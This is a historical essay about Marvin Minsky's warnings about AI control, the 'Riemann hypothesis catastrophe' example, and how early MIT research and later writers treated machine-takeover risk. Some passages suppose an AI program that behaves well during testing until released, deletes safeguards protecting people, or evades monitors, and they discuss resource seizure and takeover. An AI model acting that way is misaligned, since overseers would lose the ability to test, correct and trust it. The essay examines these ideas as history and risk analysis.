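The Wikipedia biography cites the 2003 edition for the textbook's sentence, in a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. That date is probably wrong, because the sentence opens with "Similarly" and the example before it appears to come from a 2008 work, which would put the sentence in the third edition at the earliest. Checking the books themselves would confirm the exact edition.

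The example was in circulation before either date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, according to *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The entry says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words.

None of these pages gives a date, an occasion, or any text or recording by Minsky. The textbook's sentence is second-hand, and "once" could mean any time in his career. Its mention of supercomputers doesn't help date the remark, because the wording is Russell and Norvig's. The example therefore can't be dated to the 1960s or 1970s, and a writer who uses it as evidence of what people at MIT feared in those years is guessing.

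Minsky may still well have said it. Russell and Norvig know the field well and had no obvious reason to invent the story. Minsky liked shocking illustrations, and he had been interested in automatic proof since his 1961 survey. The Wikipedia biography lists him as an adviser to the Extropy Institute, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology, so he had contact with people who enjoyed this kind of speculation. A remark he made to them in conversation or by e-mail could have reached later writers without being published, although this is only a guess.

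The example has also changed as people repeated it. In the textbook, the program "might end up" taking the Earth's resources, which suggests an unplanned outcome. Both Wikipedia articles say it "might decide" to take them, which makes this sound more deliberate. In the Alignment Forum entry, the program converts all the matter in the solar system into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. The textbook's sentence mentions neither the solar system nor any deaths, although losing the Earth's resources would probably harm people.

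### What Minsky published in 1984

The closest argument that Minsky certainly made is in his afterword to the science-fiction story *True Names* (Vinge, 1981). In the story, computer hackers who meet in a shared simulated world discover that one of its inhabitants, the Mailman, is taking over the government's computers. Bluejay Books reissued the story with Minsky's afterword in November 1984.

Most of the essay is about how people use things they don't understand, including their own minds. Minsky raises the danger when he predicts the end of programming. He expects people to stop writing out procedures step by step and instead express what they want, leaving "intention-understanding programs" to write the code. He thinks this will bring "some very serious risks" and describes three.

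People may deceive themselves about what they want. Minsky thought that people have no pure inner self with unmixed goals. If he was right, a machine that understood its owner perfectly would find several conflicting wishes, not one clear wish that only needed better words.

People may also lose track of how a wish is carried out. Minsky wrote that "it is always dangerous to leave much choice of means to any servants," whether or not people program them. The more methods a servant can choose from, the more accidents are possible, and people may not notice that it has misinterpreted their goals until it is too late to turn back.

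Minsky called the last risk the ultimate one: people might build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to build them to gain power and to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. Minsky imagined someone using the first of a genie's three wishes to ask, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" It would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of people's.

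The remark about servants contains the general principle behind the Riemann example. Mathematicians who ask a machine for a proof and let it choose the method give it an enormous range of means. They can't avoid the risk by specifying every step, as in older programming, because they would then have to find the proof themselves. The danger comes from the same freedom that makes the machine useful, so they have to decide how much of it to allow.

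But the afterword contains no mathematics program and no machine taking resources to build computers. Minsky's illustrations are also less clear-cut. He mentions Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of a charm that grants wishes with horrible consequences, and he acknowledges that a servant may misinterpret a goal "maliciously". Only the apprentice's broom closely resembles the Riemann program. Its job of fetching water is harmless, but it floods the house because nobody has told it when to stop.

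Minsky missed a better example in the story he was introducing. He wrote that the Mailman had "motives of its very own", but in the story a hacker called Erythrina discovers that the Mailman came out of a research project to protect the system. She explains that he was "only doing what he had been designed to do" and was protecting the system from everyone, including its owners. Like the Riemann program, the Mailman pursued his makers' goal further than they had intended.

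Quoting the essay needs some care because it exists in several versions. Minsky also kept one at MIT, headed *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* and dated 1 October 1984, which puts the choice of means before self-deception and words the warning differently. A later web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, carries a note that it was "considerably revised". The printed book is the safest to quote. It describes those who take the final step as "we greedy, lazy, master-minds", and the MIT copy has the same phrase. At least one online quotation has "our greedy, lazy, masterminds", which shifts the blame from everybody to an unnamed group of experts.

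Minsky had published nothing so plain in the 1960s. In 1966 he described self-improving programs and mentioned control in half a sentence, without calling its loss a danger. In 1984 he called such programs the ultimate risk, in print under his own name. This makes the fear that *Life* reported a little easier to believe, since he clearly came to hold something like it. It doesn't show that he already held it in 1970, and he may have thought about it more because a story raised it. In 1984, as in 1966, he did little with the subject. After a paragraph on fictional machines that turn on people, he moved on to whether a person could live inside a computer, and he never suggested how to prevent the accident.

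### The successors of 1994

Ten years later, in October 1994, Minsky wrote as though there might be little that needed preventing. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), he answered the title's question with a yes. He described a gradual change in which people would replace worn-out body parts to live longer, then add to their brains to become wiser, and eventually "entirely replace our brains" using nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. He also considered "mind children" that would think a million times faster than people.

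This optimistic view of succession is consistent with the 1984 warning. Someone who replaces his own brain a piece at a time is never under the control of a separate machine. If he values music and his grandchildren at the start, he has a chance to keep those values at every step. The only thing the Riemann program gets from people is one request. A person could welcome gradual replacement and still be appalled by a planet covered with computers that check zeros.

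The mind children are harder to fit into this argument because they would be separate beings. Fredkin had used nearly the same figure, a million times smarter, to argue that people couldn't keep such a machine as a servant. Parents can't control ordinary children forever either, and most are glad of it, but ordinary children grow up slowly and share most of their parents' nature. Whether the comparison is comforting depends on what the builders put into the mind children, which was the worry in 1984.

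### "A lot of testing"

After describing the Riemann example, Minsky's Wikipedia biography reports that he believed such scenarios were "hard to take seriously" because he was confident that people would test AI well before using it. He gave this reason near the end of his life, and the biography cites his Washington Post obituary for it.

The Washington Post's obituary, *Marvin Minsky, an architect of artificial intelligence, dies at 88* (2016), has a slightly different remark, from a 2015 interview. The newspaper asked him whether machines would become smarter than people and whether that would be good. Minsky replied that they would certainly become faster. He said there were many stories of how things could go bad, but "I don't see any way of ...", because he found it hard to believe that people would put such machines into wide use before testing them thoroughly. The words "hard to take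 seriously" don't appear in the obituary's first two versions, or in The Independent's reprint, *Professor Marvin Minsky*.

The remark probably comes from a conversation with Joel Achenbach, who wrote the obituary. *Who's In Control?* (Conn, 2015) mentions that Achenbach had interviewed Minsky for a long article on AI in December 2015. In the obituary Minsky is talking about stories in general, and the Riemann program does not come up. The encyclopedia put the remark and the Riemann example together, so its readers may easily conclude that Minsky had thought over his own example and rejected it, although he may never have connected the two.

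He was calm partly because he thought such machines were far off. He told the Post he was disappointed that nobody had built a machine with human-level intelligence. In Edge's *Smart Machines* he recalled that theoretical progress had begun to slow by the late 1970s, and that each expert system could do only one specialized job and showed no common sense. He also wanted faster progress. In his Web of Stories interview he expected a world with three or four billion older people and very few younger ones, where the old would need smarter machines to help them through the day. On this view, delay would also harm people. He doubted that any robot had ever put a pillow into a pillowcase.

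His reply is worth taking seriously, because engineers make most dangerous things safe by testing them. An early Riemann program with poor judgement would probably start by taking over nearby computers rather than the Earth, perhaps by filling the laboratory's disks or running itself on a colleague's computer overnight. Its makers would notice and correct the scoring before they built a stronger version. Testers could also leave an unguarded computer on the laboratory network to see whether the program took it over. And a company whose mathematics software took over its customers' computers would soon lose those customers.

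But the program in the example doesn't need anyone to install it on a large scale. One copy with a network connection might be enough, and it could get its chance during the test. If the testers prevent that by cutting off its connection, they learn only how it behaves when it can't get more computers. Under those conditions, its best option is to work on the proof with what it has. The same program might choose differently once more computers are available, without having changed or deceived anybody. If it also understands that it is in a test, it has a reason to behave well until the testers let it out, because getting out, like getting more computers, would help it with the proof.

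Even without such cunning, rare faults are easy to miss. If a program does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a thousand tests have about a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet a million runs in ordinary use would produce about ten disasters. Testers can do better by deliberately choosing difficult cases, but they have to think of those cases. A program that improves itself, like the one in Minsky's ultimate risk of 1984, may also have changed since it passed the test.

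Programs that work well alone can still go wrong together. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an abridgement of Achenbach's article, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost almost 1,000 points within minutes, partly because of very fast automated trading. The firms running these programs had their own money at stake and good reason to test them. The index rebounded, so people could study the crash and try again. Testing works best when people can recover from the failures it misses, as they could here. In the same article, Boris Katz, an AI researcher at MIT, said that people were giving machines too much power under rules they hadn't fully thought through, and that a machine might act wrongly, "But not because it wants to kill you."

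So testing is a good answer to the Riemann example as long as the program is less clever than its testers, who can let it fail on a small scale and learn from the failure. It is a weaker answer once the program can recognize a test, and weaker still if people can't recover from the first serious failure. It also requires people to be willing to wait for the results. In 2015 Minsky could hardly imagine anyone skipping the testing, but in 1984 he had expected the people building these machines to be greedy and lazy. If he was right about them in 1984, some of them would skip it.

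## What the laboratory did about the danger

Darrach's readers met researchers who seemed frightened of their own work. Frightened people usually do something, so what the laboratory did is a check on the fear that doesn't depend on how well Darrach took notes. Four questions make a fair test:

1. Did anyone publish an argument that set out the danger step by step, so that colleagues could look for mistakes in it?
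2. Did anyone put a researcher or any money on the problem?
3. Did anyone raise it with ARPA, which paid for most of the work?
4. Did anyone slow down, restrict or hold back research because of it?

These two tests are not demanding. A single memo would pass the first, and a student's thesis would pass the second. Minsky's 1966 remark about control is only half a sentence, too short to pass the first test, and the longer argument in *Life* is in Darrach's words as much as Minsky's. Fredkin's proposed international laboratory would have passed the second test if anyone had funded it.

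### What Minsky and Papert told ARPA

Minsky and Papert wrote their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* in December 1970, a month after the *Life* article. They often used the word "control" in it, but they meant the organization of programs and robots, such as which part of a vision program should direct the others.

Minsky and Papert's most relevant idea was the "demon", a standing instruction of the form "whenever X happens, do Y", which stays in the background until X occurs. Without demons, a programmer would have to insert a check everywhere X might occur, and might not know all those places. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a child can learn to avoid fires without knowing every way a fire might start. They added that the difficulty was much more serious with programs that add programs to themselves, which they expected to deal with in future.

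People would need something like a demon to keep watch on a self-improving machine. A demon could, in principle, halt a robot whenever a person came within reach, whatever the robot was doing. But the examples in the proposal involve missing lines in a picture, castling in chess, and flattery in stories. The chess example also shows why a demon would be a weak restraint. Once the king has moved, one demon erases another and then itself, and a program that can delete its own demons could delete one that protects people. Darrach had described much the same loophole when he imagined a computer countermanding its ethical test.

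A year later, Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, told the agency that "we must be very clear about the risks". They meant logical risks. They wanted programs that could reason about their own procedures, and any such system may deduce something false. As programs got better at catching unsound reasoning, the remaining contradictions would only be "buried more deeply". Minsky and Papert worried that good results would tempt researchers to give up looking for a complete theory. Their point could also be read as a serious warning about computers running a country, since a program might work well for years before it reached a contradiction that nobody had found, but they didn't draw that conclusion.

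That December they also finished a long report, *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971). According to the abstract in MIT's catalogue (*Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert, 1972), it combined technical news with "an exposition of our point of view" on the theory of intelligence, so an opinion about where intelligent machines might lead would have fitted in. The list of contents has headings on vision, learning and knowledge, but none on keeping control of machines. They may have mentioned the danger briefly under another heading, but they didn't make it one of their main subjects.

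In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (June 1973), Minsky and Papert listed 29 numbered lines of work, from English grammar to pouring coffee. None was about controlling a powerful program. The only danger to a person that they discussed was falling off a platform. They wanted a program that could watch people and warn anyone who went too near the edge.

The silence in these papers is decent evidence that nobody had the job of working on control, but poor evidence that nobody talked about it. People write proposals to get money, and a researcher who tells his funder that the work may end in catastrophe puts that money at risk. Minsky also recalled in 1983 that project after project "left no written trace at all", and that people often didn't write down their most important ideas because they could explain them in a few moments. The danger may well have come up in conversation.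 But someone who spent a year working on it would have needed a salary, and would probably have wanted to produce a thesis or a memo.

### A program that repaired its own plans

The laboratory came closest to the subject in its research on programs that understand programs. Gerald Sussman, the freshman of the vision project, was now a graduate student writing a program called HACKER. In 1973 Minsky and Papert explained it to ARPA with toy blocks:

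1. A simple program puts block A on block B. It works as long as nothing is on B.
2. Someone puts block C on B and runs the program again. It fails and reports an error.
3. The error prompts HACKER to take a general strategy, in this case making room before putting something down, and turn it into instructions for this situation.
4. HACKER adds the instructions to the program, which from then on clears B first. The program stays that way until another error leads to another repair.

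Sussman proposed storing the strategies in a very general form. For example, making room by rearranging things works both on a table and in a computer's memory, where moving scattered data together creates space for more.

Some failures need a subtler repair. Suppose the program has to put a blue block on a green one that has a pyramid on top. It takes the pyramid off and puts it on the blue block. The green block is now clear, but the program can lift only one object at a time, so it can't move the blue block with the pyramid on it. Sussman's remedy was an operation called "protection", which prevents changes to part of the situation. Before starting on a smaller goal, the program protects every known requirement of the larger goal. In this case the top of the blue block has to stay clear, so the program must put the pyramid somewhere else.

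Protection is a safety measure in a small way, because it stops a program from spoiling one thing while working on another. But it protects only what the program needs for its own goal. If a plan stacked the blocks correctly but broke a vase on the table, it would produce no error, so HACKER would repair nothing. The project was therefore research on competence, which made programs better at reaching their goals but didn't address whether people would like what happened along the way.

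HACKER was also only a modest step toward self-improvement. In these examples it repaired programs for moving blocks but did not change its own method of repair, and people supplied the strategies. Still, Minsky and Papert thought that quite complex programs could grow in this way, and someone might eventually have set a better HACKER to work on itself.

Ira Goldstein, another graduate student, was designing a monitor that would check a beginner's work and point out mistakes, including programs that would never stop. Computer scientists had long known that no monitor can catch every such program, but Minsky and Papert argued that most accidental failures to stop have simple causes. One of their example programs counts down by twos and stops only if it reaches exactly zero. It stops if it starts from 8, but from 7 it goes 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on forever. A monitor could spot this if it included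 the rule that subtracting two from an odd number always leaves an odd number.

They noted that the beginner could be another computer program. So the laboratory was planning for one machine to check programs written by another, which is sensible if machines are going to redesign machines. The monitor's weakness is that it relies on mistakes being accidental. The computer in *Life* gets around its instructions because they obstruct its goal. If it searched hard enough, it could easily find a case that the monitor misses.

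A defender of the laboratory could argue, with good reason, that people can't control a program they don't understand, so this was the right research whatever its purpose. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English, could already explain its actions by tracing each step back to a larger goal until it reached the person's request. Carl Hewitt was developing a way to annotate procedures with their intended effects, which might help to prove that the procedures would have those effects.

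But Minsky said in 1966 that a program would need the same knowledge to improve itself. Research that might help people supervise such a program therefore also brought the program closer. Minsky and Papert presented the benefits to ARPA without weighing them against this effect.

### "Again and again"

In *Life*, Minsky claimed that he had warned the Pentagon of the danger "again and again". The 1970 proposal contains a warning, which Minsky and Papert repeated. They told ARPA not to be too impressed by a conversation with SHRDLU, because the program would do much worse if the person typing changed the subject. They were being honest with a funder, but this was nearly the opposite of the warning Minsky described in *Life*, because the problem was that the machine could do less than it appeared to.

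Minsky could have raised his fears with ARPA in conversation rather than in a proposal, because for years the people in charge of his money there were men he knew well. Arthur Norberg later interviewed Minsky and Patrick Winston about those years for the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive of computing history. The abstract of *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Minsky* (1989) lists ARPA's changing attitude to AI among the topics, and the abstract of *Oral history interview with Patrick H. Winston* (1990) lists the agency's influence on the design of projects. Neither abstract mentions a warning about dangerous machines, but Minsky's 61-page transcript would be a good place to look for one.

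The claim that Minsky warned the Pentagon is so far unconfirmed, and any warnings he gave had no visible effect on what he asked it to fund. In 1971 Minsky and Papert complained that robotics research had not done enough to stimulate practical automation, and they offered to design a small robotics laboratory that other centres could easily copy. By 1973 people could use SHRDLU over ARPA's computer network, and some of the laboratory's researchers were working with Project MAC on a contract for systems to help plan logistics. Minsky could have done all this while fearing that people would hand too many decisions to computers, but he would have been helping to bring that about.

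### Work that people did restrict

The only ban Minsky mentioned in his 1983 recollections was on playing Spacewar in the daytime. Students had written the computer game and found it addictive, and the laboratory imposed the ban around 1964.

Other people at MIT did want to restrict research, for a different reason. In March 1969, during the Vietnam War, scientists and students stopped work for a day to protest the misuse of science. That November, demonstrators marched on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, and MIT later gave up the laboratory. The AI group also got most of its money from the Defense Department. The group's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) mainly summarized technical work, with a detailed account of computer vision.

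The protesters feared weapons that worked as their owners intended, so the protests are no evidence that anyone feared a machine takeover. They do weaken the excuse that AI researchers at MIT in 1970 had never heard of scientists stopping work on moral grounds, because some of their colleagues had just done so.

### Weizenbaum's different fear

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the fullest case at MIT for leaving some research undone. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview with a patient. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum saw ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, but many people thought it solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language.

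In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum feared that people would come to rely on programs nobody understood and hand over decisions that call for human judgment. *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, summarized its purpose as showing that computers ought not to do certain things and that some kinds of research ought not to happen.

Replying to a critic in *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way, at least in principle, to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs.

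The fear in Darrach's *Life* article is that computers will stop doing what people want. A solution to this control problem would have satisfied Minsky and Papert, as he reported them. Weizenbaum would have objected to a computer therapist just as strongly if it were perfectly obedient, because he thought that psychotherapy by computer would encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, however well the program worked. Obedience was part of his objection to speech recognition, because he believed that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls and that the project's chief sponsor saw it as a long step toward an automated battlefield.

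The two fears overlap when a country depends on programs that nobody understands and, as in *Life*, is afraid to switch them off. This can happen even if the programs are just old and badly documented.

### The replies

McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Even if both claims were true, they would not show that the book was wrong.

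McCarthy had a better argument about results. He saw no reason to object if a computer could cure patients. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient. The damage from a lobotomy is visible, however, whereas Weizenbaum was predicting that machine therapy would damage people's idea of what it means to be human, and a patient who felt better could reasonably ask him for evidence of that.

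Some people in the AI Laboratory were more willing to listen to Weizenbaum. A few held a short seminar with him, and one of them, Benjamin Kuipers, then wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), which set out the points he thought were good. Kuipers was hardly a convert, since he sent these points to McCarthy with praise for McCarthy's review of the book.

Kuipers agreed with Weizenbaum that computers would make unsuitable psychiatrists and judges. His reason was that they would share too little culture with the people they treated or judged. He called this a technical judgment rather than a moral one, so his objection would disappear if a computer eventually learned enough about human life, while Weizenbaum's would remain.

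Kuipers was less convincing about programs that nobody understands. Weizenbaum seemed worried that programmers with no grasp of theory would produce intelligent programs. Kuipers thought this "exceedingly unlikely" because the problems were too hard to solve without a deep theory, but evolution produced human intelligence without any theory.

Kuipers's most practical point was that computers can act in ways nobody anticipated, so it should be clear that "a human is responsible for any act of a machine" until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. This would give officials a good reason not to hand decisions to a program they don't understand, since they would get the blame, but it would not stop a machine that was already out of their control.

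Buchanan (1976), at Stanford, was also calmer than McCarthy. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he thought that even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria". Neither he nor Kuipers proposed giving up any research in response.

### Was it too early to act?

The most charitable explanation for the laboratory's inaction is that the machines were weak and the danger seemed far away. In December 1970 Minsky and Papert told ARPA that when a problem required any understanding of space, time or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". In 1973 their firmest promise was a robot that could find and replace a faulty part on a circuit board. Another robot was to make a cup of instant coffee. They said they would be surprised if any of these goals took as much as three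 years. Machines this weak posed no threat that people needed protection from, and they would have been poor subjects for experiments on controlling a superior intelligence.

But if Minsky believed the forecast in *Life*, the danger must have seemed close. According to the forecast, a machine with average human intelligence might appear as early as 1973, yet in June of that year he was asking for money to work on coffee. It seems more likely that, whatever he told Darrach, he didn't expect such a machine so soon when he planned the laboratory's work.

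Minsky and Papert were still optimistic in their proposals. In 1970 they wrote that a powerful intelligence could get its bearings in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements. At an invented rate of a hundred statements a day each, twenty people would write a million in about two years. Minsky and Papert said that nobody could reasonably start such a project without convincing prototypes. But by 1973 they were guessing that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo moon mission, and that the laboratory had already looked at "a significant fraction of what is necessary". Believing this gave them some reason to think about what would happen if they succeeded.

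The laboratory could have studied the danger of machines taking control with little effort, by assigning one student to write about the aims of such machines. I. J. Good had done this in 1959 without having one to study.

Minsky's later interviews also suggest that his main reason was not that the danger was far off. In 1990 he told WGBH that desktop computers might be powerful enough by 2000 or 2010 to do everything a human brain does, although it might take another ten or twenty years. He thought the greatest breakthrough would come when a machine could invent better ways to learn, use them to improve itself and "just take off". He said that with unlimited resources he would want more people to work on combining different ways of representing knowledge.

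Minsky changed his estimate of the date more than once between 1967 and 1990, but apart from a few paragraphs in 1984, his published work in those years was about how to build intelligent machines. The date seems to have made little difference to him, probably because he never thought control was the problem most worth his time.

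## How later writers have used the quotations

Sceptics quote Minsky's forecasts to show that AI researchers can't predict the progress of their own field. Writers on AI risk quote his remarks about control as an early warning. Some of them also say that the pioneers of AI ignored the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Minsky warned of it. Each conclusion depends a good deal on which of his words the writer quotes.

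### The failed forecast

American Heritage published a typical popular account in 2001. The article opens with Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and adds that he was "cocky enough" to say that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". It says that by 1982 he admitted the problem was one of the hardest in science. The writer had also once judged a contest for conversation programs, where one program answered a question about declawing cats by saying that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers. With this history in mind, the writer dismissed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's newer prediction that machines would rival and then exceed human intelligence early in the twenty-first century.

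Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, compared stories like this one with the original texts. He was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder that wanted to know how soon advanced AI might arrive. He had heard the argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because people have overhyped AI so often before. He concluded that the hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate what the best-known forecasts claimed.

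Later writers have not exaggerated Minsky's 1967 forecast. On page 2 of his textbook he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. American Heritage cut these words from the middle of its quotation without marking the gap. They show what Minsky meant by "substantially solved" and make it harder to defend the forecast as merely vague.

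Herbert Simon's prediction looks more reasonable when quoted in full. According to American Heritage, Simon promised around 1967 that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, and Simon's phrase was "within twenty years", which gives 1980. The 1985 date may come from a 1965 reprint. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with other people face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubted that Simon was predicting machines with general human intelligence.

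Muehlhauser used an existing collection of 65 forecasts of roughly human-level AI. Five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists of the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser put another 29 under "other", but that makes 75 in total. The 29 should probably be 19, because he also wrote that the three named groups make up about 70% of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

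Five forecasts are a small sample for calculating how much to discount anyone's predictions. The collection may also be unrepresentative. Contractors assembled it for an institute that one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded, and Muehlhauser thought people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. He declined to draw strong conclusions from it.

He noticed that it contains only three forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about specialized expert systems. This weakens the idea that AI researchers have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that human-level machines were near. The record looks more like one long period of optimism followed by about twenty quiet years.

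Many people close to the field did not share the optimism of the time. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. In 1970, Darrach had written that "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Either he had asked an unusually hopeful group, or some of them had become less hopeful by 1972.

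In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser points out that a 2015 Samsung phone is 2.9 million times faster. Minsky then bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thought that he might have been swept up in the excitement after less than 15 hours of study, mostly with optimists like Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Pierce.

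### Muehlhauser on the forecast in *Life*

Muehlhauser was most suspicious of the forecast of three to eight years. Most writers mention Minsky's denial only vaguely, if at all, but Muehlhauser collected several accounts of it. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck described a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser dates to 1970, and in Stork's book Minsky called the quotation "made up". McCorduck also quoted Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project. Raphael said that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers, and that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

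This is much stronger evidence than a complaint made years later, when Minsky would have had a reason to disown a failed forecast. Darrach's statement that he checked the forecast with other researchers is some evidence in his favor, but his honesty is in question. The chance that Minsky gave Darrach those dates as a serious forecast is no better than even. The pets line is also more doubtful, because McCorduck wrote that Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural. Muehlhauser asked whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal, which could show which quotations Minsky rejected.

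Minsky's account of what he had believed instead is harder to accept. In the interview for Stork's book, he said he had agreed with McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years" if everyone worked hard. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, when its early end was much easier to defend than 1973 would have been.

Muehlhauser quoted the forecast at length but left out what followed it in *Life*. Darrach went on to write that some computer scientists feared "the godsend may become a Golem" (the clay servant of Jewish legend), and he quoted Minsky's doubt that people could control such machines. The omission is reasonable in a study of dates, but a reader who knows the article only from Muehlhauser's excerpt would not learn that it contains a warning.

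### From a wrong date to a doubtful warning

Critics of AI risk often treat the pioneers' mistakes as a reason to distrust later warnings. One possible basis for this is that the pressures behind those mistakes still produce overstatement. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) writes that researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. He blames vague theory, the worldviews of people working on something largely unknown, and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI, all of which persist.

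The incentive to win funding doesn't explain every statement equally well. A researcher who wants Pentagon money gains by promising a clever machine soon. It is less obvious what he gains by telling the Pentagon that it is "getting into very dangerous country", as Minsky did according to Darrach. A critic could answer that danger makes a project sound powerful, and that generals want powerful things. The suspicion is fair, especially as Minsky also mentioned in *Life* how close behind the Russians were. But it would need some evidence about his motives, and it could be used to dismiss any warning from anyone who builds the technology.

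A critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reposted by TRANSCEND, makes the more substantial argument that his idea of superintelligence builds on the pioneers' discredited assumptions about thought. Some AI researchers tried to build self-improving machines like those he fears, and learned from "decades of bitter experience" that the smarter one tries to become, the harder it gets. If that is true in general, a self-improving machine's progress might slow down instead of accelerating.

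The early experiments are poor evidence for the objection, because neither Friedberg's program-writing machine nor the attempt to have the General Problem Solver improve itself got beyond the first steps. We can learn little from them about how hard the later steps would be. The objection also applies only to runaway self-improvement, and the danger that people will be afraid to switch off an essential computer doesn't depend on that.

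Some invented numbers show what a bad track record does affect. Suppose that in 1970 someone gave a 40% chance that machines able to run a country would arrive within 20 years, and a 25% chance that people would lose control of them if they did. The chance of losing control within 20 years was then

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

Suppose she learned that AI researchers habitually promise too much too soon. She might halve the first figure, which would lower the result to 5%. She would have no such reason to change the 25%, because a delay alone wouldn't make a machine easier to control, though it might if people used the extra years to prepare. So the sceptics are right that failed forecasts are a reason to feel less urgency, but those failures don't weaken the argument about control.

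The one exception is that if she had settled on 25% only because Minsky sounded worried, his bad forecast would be a reason to trust his worry less. Someone who had worked through the argument herself would not need to rely on his judgment.

I. J. Good is a clearer test than Minsky because he gave his dates in his own published writing. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that science would develop explosively in 1978, with machines tackling the hardest problems. He published this guess in the anthology for which Minsky was an editorial consultant, and 1978 is also the last year of the forecast in *Life*. By 1970 Good had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was wrong by decades, but that doesn't make his 1965 argument about machines designing machines any stronger or weaker.

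Discounting predictions because earlier ones failed can also lead to bad forecasts. American Heritage called computer conversation an "ever-receding dream", and the remark about guinea pigs gave the writer good reason to think so. Computers now converse fluently on almost any subject. Anyone who had concluded in 2001 that the pioneers' failures made later success unlikely would have underestimated progress by as much as some of the pioneers overestimated it.

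### The early warning

Not all writers who quoted Minsky's 1966 article treated it as a warning. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay of the late 1960s, uses it to support the claim that the "rabid fringe" would be right about machine intelligence in the long run. The essay includes Minsky's statement that machines would not stop near the human level, along with his half-sentence about control. It leaves out his concession that a reader might reasonably doubt that machines would ever be intelligent. The omission makes him sound surer than he was, which suited an essay mainly about whether thinking machines were coming and only secondarily about whether people could control them.

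In September 2016, fifty years after the article, Scientific American reprinted part of the same passage. The extract appeared in print in a regular column called "50, 100 & 150 Years Ago", beside items about a polio epidemic and the first tanks. The web version carried the heading "A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966". A danger from AI was an easy choice at the time for editors who had only a few sentences to show why an old item was still interesting.

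The ellipsis in the quotation removed Minsky's statement that machines would not stop near the human level, which was the article's best reason for concern. Only his half-sentence about control is left to support the heading.

Specialists in AI risk have been more cautious with Minsky. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, has entries for the ideas of Turing, von Neumann and Good, but mentions Minsky only in a "see also" list on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, for his 1984 afterword to *True Names*. A book chapter by Muehlhauser (2012) likewise cites "Minsky 1984" among earlier discussions of whether AI might surpass people and what would follow. The wiki article by pedrochaves, in *History of AI Risk Thought*, is based on Muehlhauser's series, so it can't count as a separate judgment.

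The choice of 1984 is sensible, because Minsky was much more explicit then than in 1966. His 1966 article was also less original than it may seem. The timeline quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can build only machines simpler than themselves, but above it each could build something more complex, and the process could become "explosive". Minsky's threshold, below which programs can improve only "programs much simpler than themselves", is close to the same idea.

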